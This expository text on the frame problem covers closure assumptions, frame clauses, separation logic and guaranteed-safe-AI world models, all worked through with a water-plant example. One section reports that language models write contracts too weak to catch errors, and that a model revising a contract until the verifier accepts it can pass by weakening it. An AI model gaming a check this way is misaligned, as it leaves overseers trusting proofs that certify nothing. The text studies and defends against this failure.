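This is crude, because it treats pipes as full of chlorine for as long as they count as disinfected. For plan B, CreekClean(s₃) reduces to CreekClean(s₂), because filling does not affect the creek. CreekClean(s₂) in turn reduces to CreekClean(s₁) together with the pipes *not* being disinfected in s₁. The previous step disinfected them, so CreekClean(s₃) is false, and plan B dirties the creek from every starting situation.

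Plan A flushes the pipes first. Regression reduces the claim that plan A leaves the creek clean to two conditions on the initial state: the creek is clean, and the pipes are not yet disinfected. The second condition is new, because plan A had looked harmless in every case. But if yesterday's crew disinfected the pipes and left the chlorine in them, plan A sends it into the creek, just as plan B does. The proof method found this using only one listed cause.

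Regression repeats work. In the third step above, the proof had to carry PipesDisinfected back through two unrelated actions, and such steps add up in a long plan with many fluents. Thielscher (1998), in *Towards State Update Axioms*, therefore calls successor state axioms an optimal solution only to the "representational aspect" of the frame problem, not the inferential one. Schubert had already shown a way to reduce the work. With the right closure axioms, looking up the most recent recorded value of a fluent, as STRIPS does, is a valid inference, and it is sound provided that the list of causes is complete. In his example of a robot that holds and drops things, each lookup takes constant time on average.

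### The closure assumption

Under a successor state axiom, a fluent changes *if* one of the listed causes acts, and *only if* one does. An engineer can test the "if" part by flushing the plant and looking at the filter. The "only if" part is the *closure assumption*, that the listed causes are the only ones. Bacchus and colleagues call it a completeness assumption and state that Reiter's solution depends on it.

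The closure assumption is that the listed actions have no unlisted effects (for example, filling the tank never pushes dirt back into the filter) and that nothing else happens. In the version of the situation calculus that Bacchus and colleagues use, every change in the world results from a named action, so rain that washes mud into the plant can't occur in the model unless someone has named it as an action. In *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, Schubert (1994) gives the assumption that no further relevant actions took place its own name, action closure. With both assumptions, he worked through about a dozen test problems that Erik Sandewall had collected, including the Yale shooting problem.

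We can't check either part by logic, as the muddy filter showed, but we can test the assumption against experience. It is refuted if even one filter is fouled and nobody can explain why. A thousand uneventful runs support the assumption but don't prove it, especially if none of them took place in a flood.

Schubert intends his axioms for "causally insulated, predictable worlds", without booby-trapped boxes or meteor strikes. Under one of them, an object changes place only if the robot walked and the object is either the robot itself or something it was carrying. So if the robot only picks up a box, the axiom implies that nothing anywhere changed place in the meantime, including every car and every bird. He suggests restricting such axioms to larger objects in the room, but adds that no general principle determines where to draw the boundary, because even distant agents may be able to affect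 an object.

Listing more causes does not always solve the problem. Schubert considers a traveller who plans to take the bus and needs the money in his pocket to still be there. If spending is the only listed cause of losing money, the plan can be proved to work, but a pickpocket can make that conclusion false. If theft is also listed, the proof fails, because a plan that doesn't include theft is not evidence that nobody will steal the money. The muddy filter example involved the same choice between a proof whose conclusion could be false and no proof.

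Schubert himself hoped to use probabilities. People know that a penny on the sidewalk will probably still be there tomorrow and that a dollar bill probably won't, partly because they know how passers-by respond to each. Reasoning this way starts from a premise that might be true, but its conclusions lack the certainty of a proof.

Closure axioms in Schubert's form can list a *possible* cause without implying that it always acts. His example is a robot that goes to one of two neighbouring windows and may or may not end up next to the other one too. A STRIPS-style program would treat the robot as still not next to the second window, because no list mentions it. Schubert's axiom states that the robot can come to be next to a thing only by going to something not far from it. This leaves open whether the robot is next to the second window, but still implies that it is not next to a distant door.

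### Indirect effects

Lists of direct effects are often incomplete because one change brings about another. Suppose the modeller adds a fluent WaterSafe, which is true exactly when the pipes are disinfected and the filter is clean. No action has WaterSafe on its list of effects, so the recipe yields an axiom under which it never changes. But when a flush cleans the dirty filter of a disinfected plant, WaterSafe must become true by definition, which contradicts the axiom. Bacchus and colleagues exclude such *state constraints* from the simple solution because they can contain hidden effects, which make the completeness assumption false.

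When the constraint is a definition, the modeller can easily handle it by writing no successor state axiom for WaterSafe and working out its value from the pipes and the filter, much as STRIPS worked out "next to" from the positions of the boxes. Schubert proves a longer case of this kind, in which a robot picks up a blue box with a cup in it and carries it to another place. It follows that the cup arrives there too, that the box is still blue and that a doormat elsewhere has not moved. If there was also a video camera where the robot started, nothing follows about where the camera ends up, which is correct because it may be attached to the robot.

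Other constraints link fluents without defining one in terms of the rest, and they raise the Yale shooting problem again. Fangzhen Lin gave the standard example in 1995. A suitcase has two latches and a spring, and whenever both latches are up, the suitcase is open. The suitcase is closed, with one latch up and one down, when someone flips the lowered latch up. To satisfy the constraint, either the suitcase must spring open or the other latch must snap down and keep it closed. Each outcome involves one extra change, so minimising change cannot decide between them.

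People choose the first outcome without hesitation because they know which way the causation runs. An ordinary implication lacks this direction. "If both latches are up, the suitcase is open" is logically equivalent to "if the suitcase is closed, at least one latch is down". Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues point out that if the rule that shooting a loaded gun kills were an ordinary implication, it could be turned round in the same way, and shooting at a living person would unload the gun.

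Lin's repair added an axiom that the latches being up *causes* the suitcase to be open, with a separate predicate for being caused. It let a fluent change only when something causes the change. Norman McCain and Hudson Turner reached a similar result in the same year by treating causal laws as one-way rules of inference. They allowed a state to follow an action only if everything true in it is a direct effect of the action, was true before, or follows from such facts by the causal laws. The first latch cannot snap down, because its being down is not a direct effect of flipping the second latch, was not true before, and does not follow from any causal law.

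Causal laws suit the water plant well. Two laws, that chlorine kills waterweed and that dead weed clogs the filter, are enough to derive the clog from a single listed effect of the flush. The modeller doesn't need to trace the chain separately for every action that might start it. For some kinds of constraint, logicians can also compile the laws into successor state axioms, so regression works as before.

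However, the list of laws can also be incomplete. If the modeller leaves out the law about dead weed, the flush has no derived effect on the filter, and the verifier will prove that a filter that is clean after the flush stays clean. The closure assumption is now that the model lists all the direct effects and all the laws that pass them on, rather than all the effects.

### What "solved" means, and where the assumption holds

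The technical frame problem is considered largely solved because researchers can now state the non-effects of actions briefly, prove plans correct with ordinary logic and handle many indirect effects. The subtitle of Reiter's paper, which begins "A Simple Solution (Sometimes)", also mentions a completeness result, but that result is about regression as a method of proof. The completeness of the list of causes is an assumption in every version of the solution.

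Logicians don't regard this as an oversight. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues discuss the related problem of unlisted preconditions, where flipping a switch fails to light a bulb because a distant war has destroyed the power line. In their view this difficulty arises as soon as anyone builds a model, and reflects the gap between a physical situation and any representation of it. A logic of action begins after someone has chosen the fluents and the causes. (Fodor's fridgeons show that even the choice of fluents needs a justification from outside the logic.)

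How well the assumption that only the listed causes act holds depends on the domain. It is true in chess because the rules define what a move changes, including odd cases such as capturing a pawn *en passant*, where the captured pawn is not on the square the capturing pawn moves to. Knocking over the board is not a chess move, so the players restore the position.

In a database, the assumption is true to the extent that software enforces it. If only certain programs have permission to write to a record, only those programs or a machine fault can change it, and an engineer can look up which programs have permission.

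An industrial plant is a physical system, so stipulating the closure assumption doesn't make it true. But the people who design and run the plant can do a lot to make the assumption reasonable, such as sealing the tank, tracing every pipe, putting sensors on the valves and recording everything that crosses the boundary. At the town's plant, this work would show that the intake lets in river water, which carries mud during a storm. A closure axiom for the filter would then have to include storms, and the operators could meet its condition by closing the intake when a storm is forecast. Their confidence in the list of causes would come from having inspected the plant. It would be weaker if a program had selected the plan from thousands, since that plan might work only because of a cause that the list omits.

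Robots in offices fall in between. Bacchus and colleagues mention a mail delivery program that runs on two different robots and is written in GOLOG, a programming language built on successor state axioms. People also open and close doors and walk off with parcels, so the robot's actions are not the only causes of change in a corridor. A delivery robot can tolerate this because it can look again and replan, and because a late letter does little harm.

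Inspecting the plant is not enough for the creek, because a complete list of what can make CreekClean false would also include farms, storms and other towns upstream, which the plant's engineers neither built nor control. A certificate could cover only the weaker claim that the plan itself adds nothing harmful to the creek. The list could then leave out the farms, but it would have to include every route by which something from the plant can reach the water: the drain, a leaking pipe, seepage through the soil, and a truck that takes the old filter to a dump further up the valley.

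## Confining a program to what it names

An engineer can't be certain of having found every way a water plant could affect a creek, but a verifier can sometimes find every way a program could change memory, because the program changes memory only through instructions that write to it, and the verifier can read all of those instructions. Software is therefore the strongest counterexample to the claim that nobody can certify that things a specification doesn't mention will stay unchanged.

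### A deposit that changes the owner

Programmers usually specify a procedure with a *contract*. It consists of a precondition, which must be true when the procedure starts, and a postcondition, which must be true when it ends. Rivera and Meyer (2018), in *AutoFrame*, use the example of a deposit into a bank account. Its postcondition is

balance = old balance + sum,

where "old balance" means the balance before the deposit. Now suppose that the procedure consists of these two lines:

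- balance := balance + sum
- owner := "Mallory"

This procedure meets the postcondition, and a verifier will prove that it does, although it gives the account away.

Adding "owner = old owner", "bank = old bank" and so on to the postcondition would bring back frame axioms, with the same drawbacks. Rivera and Meyer point out another drawback in software. If someone defines a special kind of account with extra properties, the contracts for ordinary accounts may need changing too.

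*On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995), the classic paper on the problem, applies the idea behind Reiter's successor state axioms to software. For each property, the specifier lists the procedures that may change it. If only a transfer of ownership may change an account's owner, then a deposit that changes the owner violates the specification.

Most verification tools start from the procedure instead. Its contract includes a *frame clause*, which lists everything the procedure may change. The keyword is "modifies" in the programming language Dafny and "assignable" in JML, a specification language for Java. With the clause "modifies balance", the contract implicitly includes p = old p for every other property p. The contract for deposits therefore doesn't need to change when a new property is added to accounts.

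This has the same form as the single formula that replaced the plant's frame axioms, but the verifier doesn't have to assume it. It can go through the procedure's code and reject any instruction that writes to an unlisted property, such as the line that changes the owner. The claim that only the listed causes act, which was an assumption about the world in planning, can be proved for a program because the code contains all the causes.

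### Two names for one memory cell

Reading the left-hand sides of assignments is not enough to check a frame clause. In many languages a variable can hold a *reference*, in effect the address of some data in memory, and two variables can hold the same reference, which is called *aliasing*. For example, if alice.savings and bob.joint refer to the same account, a deposit through alice.savings also changes the balance of bob.joint, although no instruction mentions Bob.

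A fixed list of names also works badly for data that grows. If a program keeps its customers in a chain of records and adds a record for each new one, nobody can name all the records in advance. In 2006 Ioannis Kassios proposed *dynamic frames*, which let a specification refer to the set of memory locations that a data structure occupies at a given moment. The specification can permit a procedure to change the locations in that set, and the set may grow only by taking in newly allocated memory. If two chains share no locations at the start, adding a customer to one leaves the other unchanged, and the chains still share no locations afterwards. Dafny's frame clauses use a version of this idea.

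Rivera and Meyer's tool, AutoFrame, writes frame clauses automatically. For each procedure, it works out a set of properties meant to include everything the code can change, though the set may include more. If the code changes either a or b depending on some condition, the tool ignores the condition and lists both. A companion tool tracks which names may refer to the same object, so that an assignment through one name counts as a change under all of them.

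Rivera and Meyer tried AutoFrame on EiffelBase 2, a library of about 8,000 lines that other programmers had already verified using 169 handwritten frame clauses. It produced the same 169 clauses in about 25 seconds. It also processed a graphics library of 150,000 lines in just under four minutes. That library had no handwritten clauses to compare with, so Rivera and Meyer checked a random sample by hand and found no inconsistencies.

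The exact match is good evidence that a tool can recover frame clauses from clean, fully specified code. But Rivera and Meyer haven't proved that the tool never misses a change. It follows a loop for only three passes, so it could in principle miss a change that first happens on the fourth. It also can't handle procedures whose code is unavailable, such as input and output routines written in another language. This is a problem for a safety certificate because a program uses those routines to affect anything outside itself.

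A broader objection is that inferring frame clauses from code can hide mistakes. If the deposit changes the owner by mistake, the tool will correctly list the owner as something the deposit changes, and the verifier will then accept the mistake. Rivera and Meyer respond by comparing the properties that the code changes with those that the postcondition mentions. In the fully specified software they have seen, anyone who wants a property to change also states how it should change. The faulty deposit fails this check because its postcondition mentions only the balance. Every routine in EiffelBase 2 passed, as expected of a verified library. The check still relies on a person to write a postcondition stating what the procedure is for.

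### The separating conjunction and the frame rule

*Separation logic* handles aliasing in the meaning of its formulas. John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and several colleagues developed it around 2000. It extends an older logic by Tony Hoare, whose basic statements are triples of the form {P} C {Q}. A triple means that if P is true when program C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true at the end.

In separation logic, P and Q describe a *heap*, a set of memory cells that each have an address and contents. Two kinds of formula do most of the work:

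- **x ↦ 3** means that the heap consists of exactly one cell, with address x and contents 3.
- **P * Q** means that the heap splits into two parts with no cell in common, and that P is true of one part and Q of the other. The star is the *separating conjunction*.

The formula x ↦ 3 * y ↦ 5 therefore describes a heap of exactly two cells. It also implies that x and y are different addresses, because a single cell can't be in both parts.

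The triple has a stronger meaning than in Hoare's original logic because it holds only if C also never *faults* on a heap that satisfies P. A fault is an attempt to read or write a cell that isn't in the heap. So P has to describe every existing cell that C might use. These cells make up the program's *footprint*.

The *frame rule* extends a proof about the footprint to a larger memory:

from {P} C {Q}, infer {P * R} C {Q * R},

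provided that C doesn't assign a new value to any variable that R mentions.

For example, let C be the command [x] := 7, which stores 7 in the cell at address x. We want to show that C does not change the contents of another cell, at address y.

1. The logic has an axiom about writing to a single cell, and it gives {x ↦ 3} [x] := 7 {x ↦ 7}.
2. Let R be y ↦ 5. The command changes the contents of a cell and leaves the variables x and y themselves as they are, so the condition on the rule is met.
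3. The frame rule gives {x ↦ 3 * y ↦ 5} [x] := 7 {x ↦ 7 * y ↦ 5}.

So the cell at y still contains 5. If memory held a million more cells, R could describe them all without changing step 1.

The star is essential because it excludes the case where x and y are the same address. With an ordinary "and", the starting condition would be "the cell at x contains 3 and the cell at y contains 3", which can be true of a single cell. The command would then change that cell to 7, and a rule that carried over the claim about y would lead to a false conclusion.

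The condition about variables is needed too. The command x := x + 1 doesn't touch any memory cell, so its footprint is empty. If R is x ↦ 5, the cell that x pointed to still contains 5 after the command, but x now holds the next address, so R is false.

### Why R can be anything

R doesn't have to be a fact that the person who proved the program had in mind. To see why, we need two properties of the machine on which the program runs:

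- If C runs without a fault on some heap, it also runs without a fault on that heap with extra cells added.
- On the larger heap, C leaves the extra cells as they were, and it does nothing to the rest that it couldn't also have done without them.

Both properties come from the way programs reach memory. On the smaller heap, any access to one of the extra cells would have been a fault, so a program that never faults there never tries to access them. If the program asks for new memory, it gets cells that nobody is using. Given these properties, the frame rule follows in four steps:

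1. Take any heap that satisfies P * R. It splits into two parts, one that satisfies P and one that satisfies R.
2. By the triple {P} C {Q}, C doesn't fault when it runs on the first part alone.
3. On the whole heap, C therefore doesn't fault either. It leaves the part for R unchanged, and if it finishes, the other part satisfies Q.
4. R is still true of its part, since neither the cells there nor the variables in R have changed. The whole heap therefore satisfies Q * R.

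None of these steps depends on what R is about. Suppose a program controls the town's water plant by writing to three memory cells, one for each valve, and the same computer stores the town's water bills. If someone proves that the program's footprint consists of those three cells, it follows that the program doesn't change anybody's bill. It also doesn't change a list of birthdays that an employee saves on the machine a year later, and the person who wrote the proof didn't have to consider either.

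The triple in step 1 of the example mentions only the cell at x, yet it rules out a change to the cell at y. This may seem to contradict the earlier argument that no sentence about a specification's variables can forbid an effect on anything else.

The triple specifies the value at x before and after the command, and it also requires that the command can run on a heap whose only cell is the one at x. A command that wrote to y could not run there. Together with the two properties of the machine, this requirement implies that y is unchanged, so nobody has to list the cells that stay the same.

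On a real computer, a write to the wrong address may silently overwrite something instead of causing a visible fault. A proved program avoids this problem because the proof shows that it never attempts such a write. For programs without a proof, operating systems provide cruder protection by giving each running program its own region of memory. The processor stops a program that tries to write outside its region.

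The machine's properties have to be checked too, and it is easy to design a command that breaks them. Suppose a command stores 7 at x if at least 100 cells are free and 8 otherwise. On a large machine, it always stores 7 when only the cell at x is in use, but it stores 8 when memory is almost full. The command doesn't change the extra cells in use, but their presence makes it false that x holds 7 afterward. A logic with a frame rule has to exclude commands of this kind or treat free memory as part of the footprint.

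So it is possible to prove that things stay unchanged even when nobody has listed them, but only if every route of influence is known and guarded. This condition is demanding, but computer memory can meet it because engineers designed memory to have very few routes. An instruction can reach a cell only through its address, and a verifier can check all the addresses that a program can use.

The same proof doesn't protect the creek. One of the three cells in the plant's footprint controls the drain valve, and when the program writes "open" to it, chlorinated water may flow into the creek. The frame rule covers every memory cell outside the footprint, but the creek isn't a memory cell. To protect it in the same way, engineers would need a physical counterpart of a footprint, such as a strict limit on the plant's energy, materials or connections.

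### Bugs at the edge of the proof

Even a proof about software depends on assumptions about things outside the proved code, such as the network, the disk and the libraries. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for cases where such assumptions fail in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems in which several servers keep copies of the same data. All three had machine-checked proofs, though not in separation logic. Over more than eight months, they read the code, tested it under conditions such as duplicated messages and failed disk operations, and found 16 bugs.

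| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Shim layer (unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, disk and libraries) | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| The verified protocols themselves | 0 |

The protocols, which are the rules by which the servers agree on the data, are notoriously hard to implement correctly. The researchers found many protocol bugs even in mature unverified systems, so the zero in the last row is good evidence that verification works for what it covers.

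Most of the other bugs were inward influences. For example, Chapar's servers sent updates to each other over connections that can lose or duplicate messages, but the algorithm assumed a reliable network. A duplicated old update could overwrite a newer one.

Another bug in Chapar shows how changing a variable that a proof omits can corrupt data the proof was supposed to protect. The omitted variable was an internal buffer in a library function. When a message was too large to send, the function failed but kept the beginning of the message in the buffer. This leftover text could then become attached to a later message, and other servers would store data that no client had sent.

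In Verdi, a server crashed when another server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up. A function from verified code had used up the stack, a part of memory. The proof covered the function's results but not how much stack memory it needed.

The bug in IronFleet's specification resembles the duplicate payment request in AppWorld. The specification didn't require the server to carry out each request exactly once. The server behaved correctly because it had code to discard duplicates, but when the researchers disabled that code by changing seven lines, the altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers answered that they had known about this and didn't consider it part of the property they had set out to prove. Even so, an application built on the altered server could carry out the same request twice.

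The bugs in the verification tools are more worrying in principle, because two of the three could have made a tool accept an incorrect program.

The study covers only three research prototypes, and Fonseca and colleagues caution against generalizing from 16 bugs. They did not look for bugs in the operating system, the core of the verifier or the hardware, so the table can't show how often those fail. Hardware can break the memory model, because a physical fault can change a cell that no instruction wrote to.

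The location of the bugs suggests that extra effort would help at the boundary. The code there typically amounted to a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs relied on. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three, and the researchers found no bugs in its shim layer. They also built tests for the boundary that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. When a proof depends on a few explicit assumptions, people can at least test them one by one.

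### Contracts written by language models

Large language models can now write a program's contract as well as its code. A verifier checks whether the code meets the contract, but not whether the contract is strong enough.

Several benchmarks have found model-written contracts that are too weak. In one case from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a correct answer had to pair up numbers whose only common factor is 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a postcondition that required only that the two numbers not both be even, so it accepted 3 and 6. In *Spec-Harness* (2026), a model wrote a contract for a procedure that switches letters between upper and lower case. The verifier found no errors, although the contract allowed a lowercase letter to become any capital letter. *VERINA* (2025) reports similar omissions, including a precondition that was just "true" and so ignored every stated constraint.

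Models also make more obvious mistakes. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) attributed 54 percent of 50 incorrect sets of postconditions from GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 to misuse of the specification language or its functions. More than half of the Java mistakes in this group involved the "old" operator, which refers to a value before the procedure ran, as in "owner = old owner". Such mistakes usually cause an error message, so they are easier to notice than a contract that permits too much, which still results in a valid proof.

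These examples concern the results that a procedure should produce. In *AutoFraming*, Zhou, Luo and Xu (2026) measured a different omission, the missing frame condition, using 84 C functions from real systems, including an operating system for small devices and code that reads security certificates. Preguss, which they describe as the state-of-the-art tool for writing contracts with a language model, produced an error-free frame for only 28 of the functions. Yet the verifier proved 94 percent of the individual claims that Preguss's contracts generated, so anyone who judged the contracts by that percentage would have missed most of the faulty frames.

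One of their examples involves aliasing. A function reads two numbers from an array and stores their sum at an address that the caller supplies. Preguss generated a contract under which the function may change only the contents of that address, and the verifier proved the contract in full. But a caller may supply the address of the array's second slot. If the array contains 3 and 5, the function first copies the 3 into the second slot, overwriting the 5. It then adds 3 and 3 and stores 6 instead of 8. The contract should have required that the array and the result address not overlap, a condition that separation logic expresses with the star.

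Zhou and colleagues' own tool finds the frame by ordinary program analysis. It works out which locations a function writes to, which inputs affect the values written there, and which regions of memory must not overlap. It turns this information into fixed clauses, and the language model writes the rest of the contract around them. The researchers also used their tool to repair the contracts from Preguss, and compared this with simply asking a language model to improve them:

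| Contracts for the 84 functions | Error-free frames | Claims proved |
|---|---|---|
| Preguss alone | 28 | 94.0% |
| Preguss, then revision by a language model | 52 | 93.2% |
| Preguss, then AutoFraming | 80 | 96.8% |

The claims-proved column barely changes, while the number of good frames almost triples. The gain was smaller on 51 simpler functions from a tutorial, where AutoFraming raised the number of error-free frames from 41 with Preguss alone to 50.

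Missing or faulty frame conditions are therefore a measured failure of model-written contracts, but the figure of 28 out of 84 should be read with care. To count as error-free, a contract also had to state correctly which inputs each written value depends on, so it could fail even if it named every location the function writes to. A proof that took too long also counted as a failure. The researchers designed both the test and the tool that did best on it, and they left out functions whose contracts need more complicated definitions. They built their tool with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the results don't show how well later models would do.

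Some of the improvement comes from restricting what the language model may change. A model that revises a contract until the verifier accepts it can succeed by weakening the contract. AutoFraming rejects any revision that deletes or weakens the clauses from the program analysis. When Zhou and colleagues removed the step that turns the analysis into fixed clauses, the number of error-free frames fell from 78 to 54, even though the model still received the analysis results.

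These clauses describe what the code does, so they have the same weakness as the clauses AutoFrame infers. For the faulty deposit, the analysis would correctly report that the owner changes, but somebody would still have to notice that it shouldn't.

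## Allowing for everything the model does not settle

Outside software, nobody can inspect every cause of change, so any model of a water plant or a power grid will have gaps. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI accept this and propose that wherever the model can't determine what will happen, it should allow for everything that might, and the proof should hold in every case.

### Soundness without exactness

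Engineers have long worked this way. A bridge designer shows that the bridge will stand under the heaviest load the road could bring, even with the weakest steel the supplier could deliver, so she doesn't need to predict which trucks will cross it. Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, use bridges to illustrate what theory can add to testing. About a quarter of the bridges from the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper understanding of engineering later cut the rate to below 0.4 percent per decade.

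Nora Ammann, another co-author, explains the principle in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). A model might contain only the claim that some temperature will stay below 50. The claim can be true even if nobody knows what the temperature will be, and it is enough for any proof that needs only the limit.

In the earlier notation for sound abstraction, the modeller enlarges M(p), the set of histories the model allows, until it includes every history that could really occur. A larger set is more likely to be sound, but it lets the verifier approve fewer plans. At the far end of the scale that Dalrymple and colleagues set out, there is no world model, and a specification must hold in every possible world. Claims about the system's own outputs could still pass, but a claim that the tank won't overflow could not, because in some possible world the valves are broken.

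### Chance and ignorance

Probability suits events with a known frequency. If a pump has failed in 2 of every 100 starts for years, the model can give each start a 2 percent chance of failure. When nobody knows the frequency, the model can use *nondeterminism*, which means listing the possible outcomes without probabilities. A proof then has to hold for every outcome listed.

Suppose an operator sometimes opens the plant's intake by hand during a storm, which always fouls the filter. A modeller who has no idea how often this happens might write down 50 percent. The verifier will then treat that guess as a fact about the operator and certify that the filter has at most a 50 percent chance of being fouled in a storm. If this operator opens the intake in every storm, the certificate is wrong. With a nondeterministic model, the verifier must instead consider an operator who always opens the intake,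 one who never does, and one who does it only at the worst possible moment. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people in general this way, because it may not be possible to build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to inspect.

The two can also be combined. A standard model for planning under uncertainty is the *Markov decision process*, which gives one probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. The formal definition in the appendix to the guaranteed safe AI paper is more general. There, a world model is a function

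m: S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S)),

where S is the set of states, A the set of actions and O the set of possible observations. Δ(O × S) contains all the probability distributions over what the AI observes and which state comes next, and 𝒫 means "the subsets of". So for each state and action, the model returns a *set* of distributions. If the set has one member, the model is an ordinary probabilistic one. If it contains every distribution over some list of outcomes, the model leaves the choice among those outcomes completely open.

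An *interval Markov decision process* lies in between. It gives a lower and an upper limit for each probability, and its sets contain all the distributions within those limits. *Imprecise probability* is the general name for reasoning with sets of distributions. An event then has a lowest and a highest probability, and a safety proof uses whichever is worse.

For example, suppose that each of plan A's three steps can fail because a valve sticks. The model doesn't include the corrosion inside the valves. The engineers know only that the chance of failure at each step lies between 0.01 and 0.05, whatever happened at the earlier steps. The plan succeeds if no step fails. To find the worst case, the verifier works backwards:

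1. With no steps left, success is certain.
2. With one step left, the worst value in the interval is 0.05, so the chance of success is at least 0.95.
3. With two steps left, it is at least 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025.
4. With three steps left, it is at least 0.95 × 0.9025, or about 0.857.

The chance that the plan fails is therefore at most 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. In the best case it is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 percent. If the specification tolerates a failure rate of 10 percent, the verifier must reject the plan, even though the true rate may be as low as 3 percent.

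This calculation doesn't assume that the failures are independent. The chance of failure may rise from 0.01 to 0.05 after the first valve has worked, as long as it stays in the interval. But the calculation does require the phrase "whatever happened at the earlier steps". If 0.05 were only the overall chance of failure at each step, the three failures could all occur in different runs, and the plan would fail in 15 percent of runs.

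### When the model itself may be wrong

The interval could also be wrong. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for this case. Suppose that at each of n steps the world model is wrong with probability at most ε. If a policy (a rule for choosing actions) provably meets the specification according to the model, then it meets the specification in reality with probability at least

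(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The reasoning is the same as for the valves. The model is right at all n steps with at least this probability, and the proof applies whenever it is.

| Chance of error per step (ε) | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.00001 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

These figures are lower limits on the chance of staying safe. The real chance may be much higher than 37 percent, because a wrong prediction often does no harm, but the proof doesn't establish that it is. A controller that acts once a second takes 1,000 steps in less than 17 minutes, so useful certificates need very small values of ε.

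The proof doesn't give a value for ε either. Suppose the operators have watched the plant for 1,000 steps without a single wrong prediction. If the steps are independent and alike, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that ε is below about 0.003. At that value, the lower limit for the next 1,000 steps is about 5 percent.

Future conditions may also differ from past ones. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a test driver's intervention. This suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles, but the estimate could become wrong if human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

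### The creek as an unknown

Intervals and error rates handle inward influence well. The model does not need to describe metal or weather to cover corrosion and storms, as long as it allows for what they can do to the tank, the pipes and the filter. Engineers then need to assume only that the limits are wide enough, rather than that the listed causes are the only ones. They can often defend this weaker assumption with test records and a margin of safety.

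Outward effects are different because they need not make any of the model's predictions wrong. Plan B can poison the creek and kill the fish even when ε is zero and the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ equals 1.

A cautious modeller could add the creek as a variable. Let c be the amount of chlorine from the plant that reaches the creek in a day, and suppose a biologist judges that the creek can tolerate 10 grams. The modeller doesn't know all the routes the chlorine might take, so she allows c to have any value. The worst case is now a dead creek, whatever the plant does. The verifier therefore rejects plan B, but also plan A and a plan to do nothing all day.

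To approve anything, the verifier needs a limit on c from outside the model. Suppose the water in the plant normally contains 5 grams of chlorine in total, and disinfecting the pipes adds another 500. Because matter is conserved, no more chlorine can leave the plant than is there, which gives one limit. Another could come from a pressure test showing that the pipes, when closed, leak at most 0.5 percent of their contents a day.

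| What the model assumes about c | Do nothing | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| At most the chlorine on site | 5 g, accepted | 505 g, rejected | 505 g, rejected |
| The same, and closed pipes leak at most 0.5% a day | 5 g, accepted | 7.5 g, accepted | 505 g, rejected |

In the last row, plan A's flush can carry away the original 5 grams, and at most 2.5 of the 500 grams that arrive later can leak out. Plan B flushes the pipes while they contain the 500 grams.

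This example shows the approach at its best. The limit from conservation covers every route to the creek, including cracks and seepage that nobody has listed, without a simulation of the water's flow. The verifier can tell the harmless plan from the harmful one using two facts that an inspector can check.

But somebody still had to think of the creek and of chlorine. The certificate for plan A doesn't cover old lead that the flush might stir up in the drain. Adding a variable for "any other harm" wouldn't help, because the verifier would go back to rejecting everything unless that variable had a limit, and measuring chlorine couldn't give us that limit.

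### Has the problem only moved?

Critics have argued that the hard part is the model and that a proof does little to help with it. Ammann quotes Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which objects that proofs will only ever be about "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson's example is the lander that brought the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed, but no guarantee that the landing would succeed or even that the computer wouldn't short-circuit.

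Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular tool for testing software, made a related objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks a world model, a specification and a verifier leave the problem unsolved and have "just moved it around a bit", since someone now has to convince him that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

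Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model but replies that safety usually requires only a limit, not an exact prediction. A limit can hold for many different starting conditions, so the modeller doesn't need the complete data about the initial state that Dickson had suggested was necessary. Ammann also rejects the choice between perfect certainty and mere estimates, because a proof that the chance of overheating is at most 1 percent is neither. Every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, but in this one they are written down, so other people can dispute them.

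The water plant example partly supports both sides. Moving the problem was useful, because "the closed pipes leak at most 0.5 percent a day" is much easier to check than "plan A does not harm the creek". But Hatfield-Dodds is right that the proof adds nothing to the evidence for the leak rate. If the pressure test was faulty, the certificate is worthless, however carefully the verifier checked the proof.

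Dalrymple and colleagues give another reason to expect good enough models. The most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that can reliably carry out complicated plans. If an AI can do that, they argue, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is plausible for the variables the AI's success depends on, but less convincing for side effects, since an AI can reliably fill the tank without being able to predict anything about the creek.

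The two sides also disagree about machines that make DNA to order. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann answers that a sound limit requires much less. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. Because the test allows for the worst, it would also exclude some helpful gene therapies. Even this test is beyond current capabilities, and Ammann acknowledges the same of the larger screening system it would belong to. It also covers only entry into human cells, so a sequence for a toxin or a crop disease could pass.

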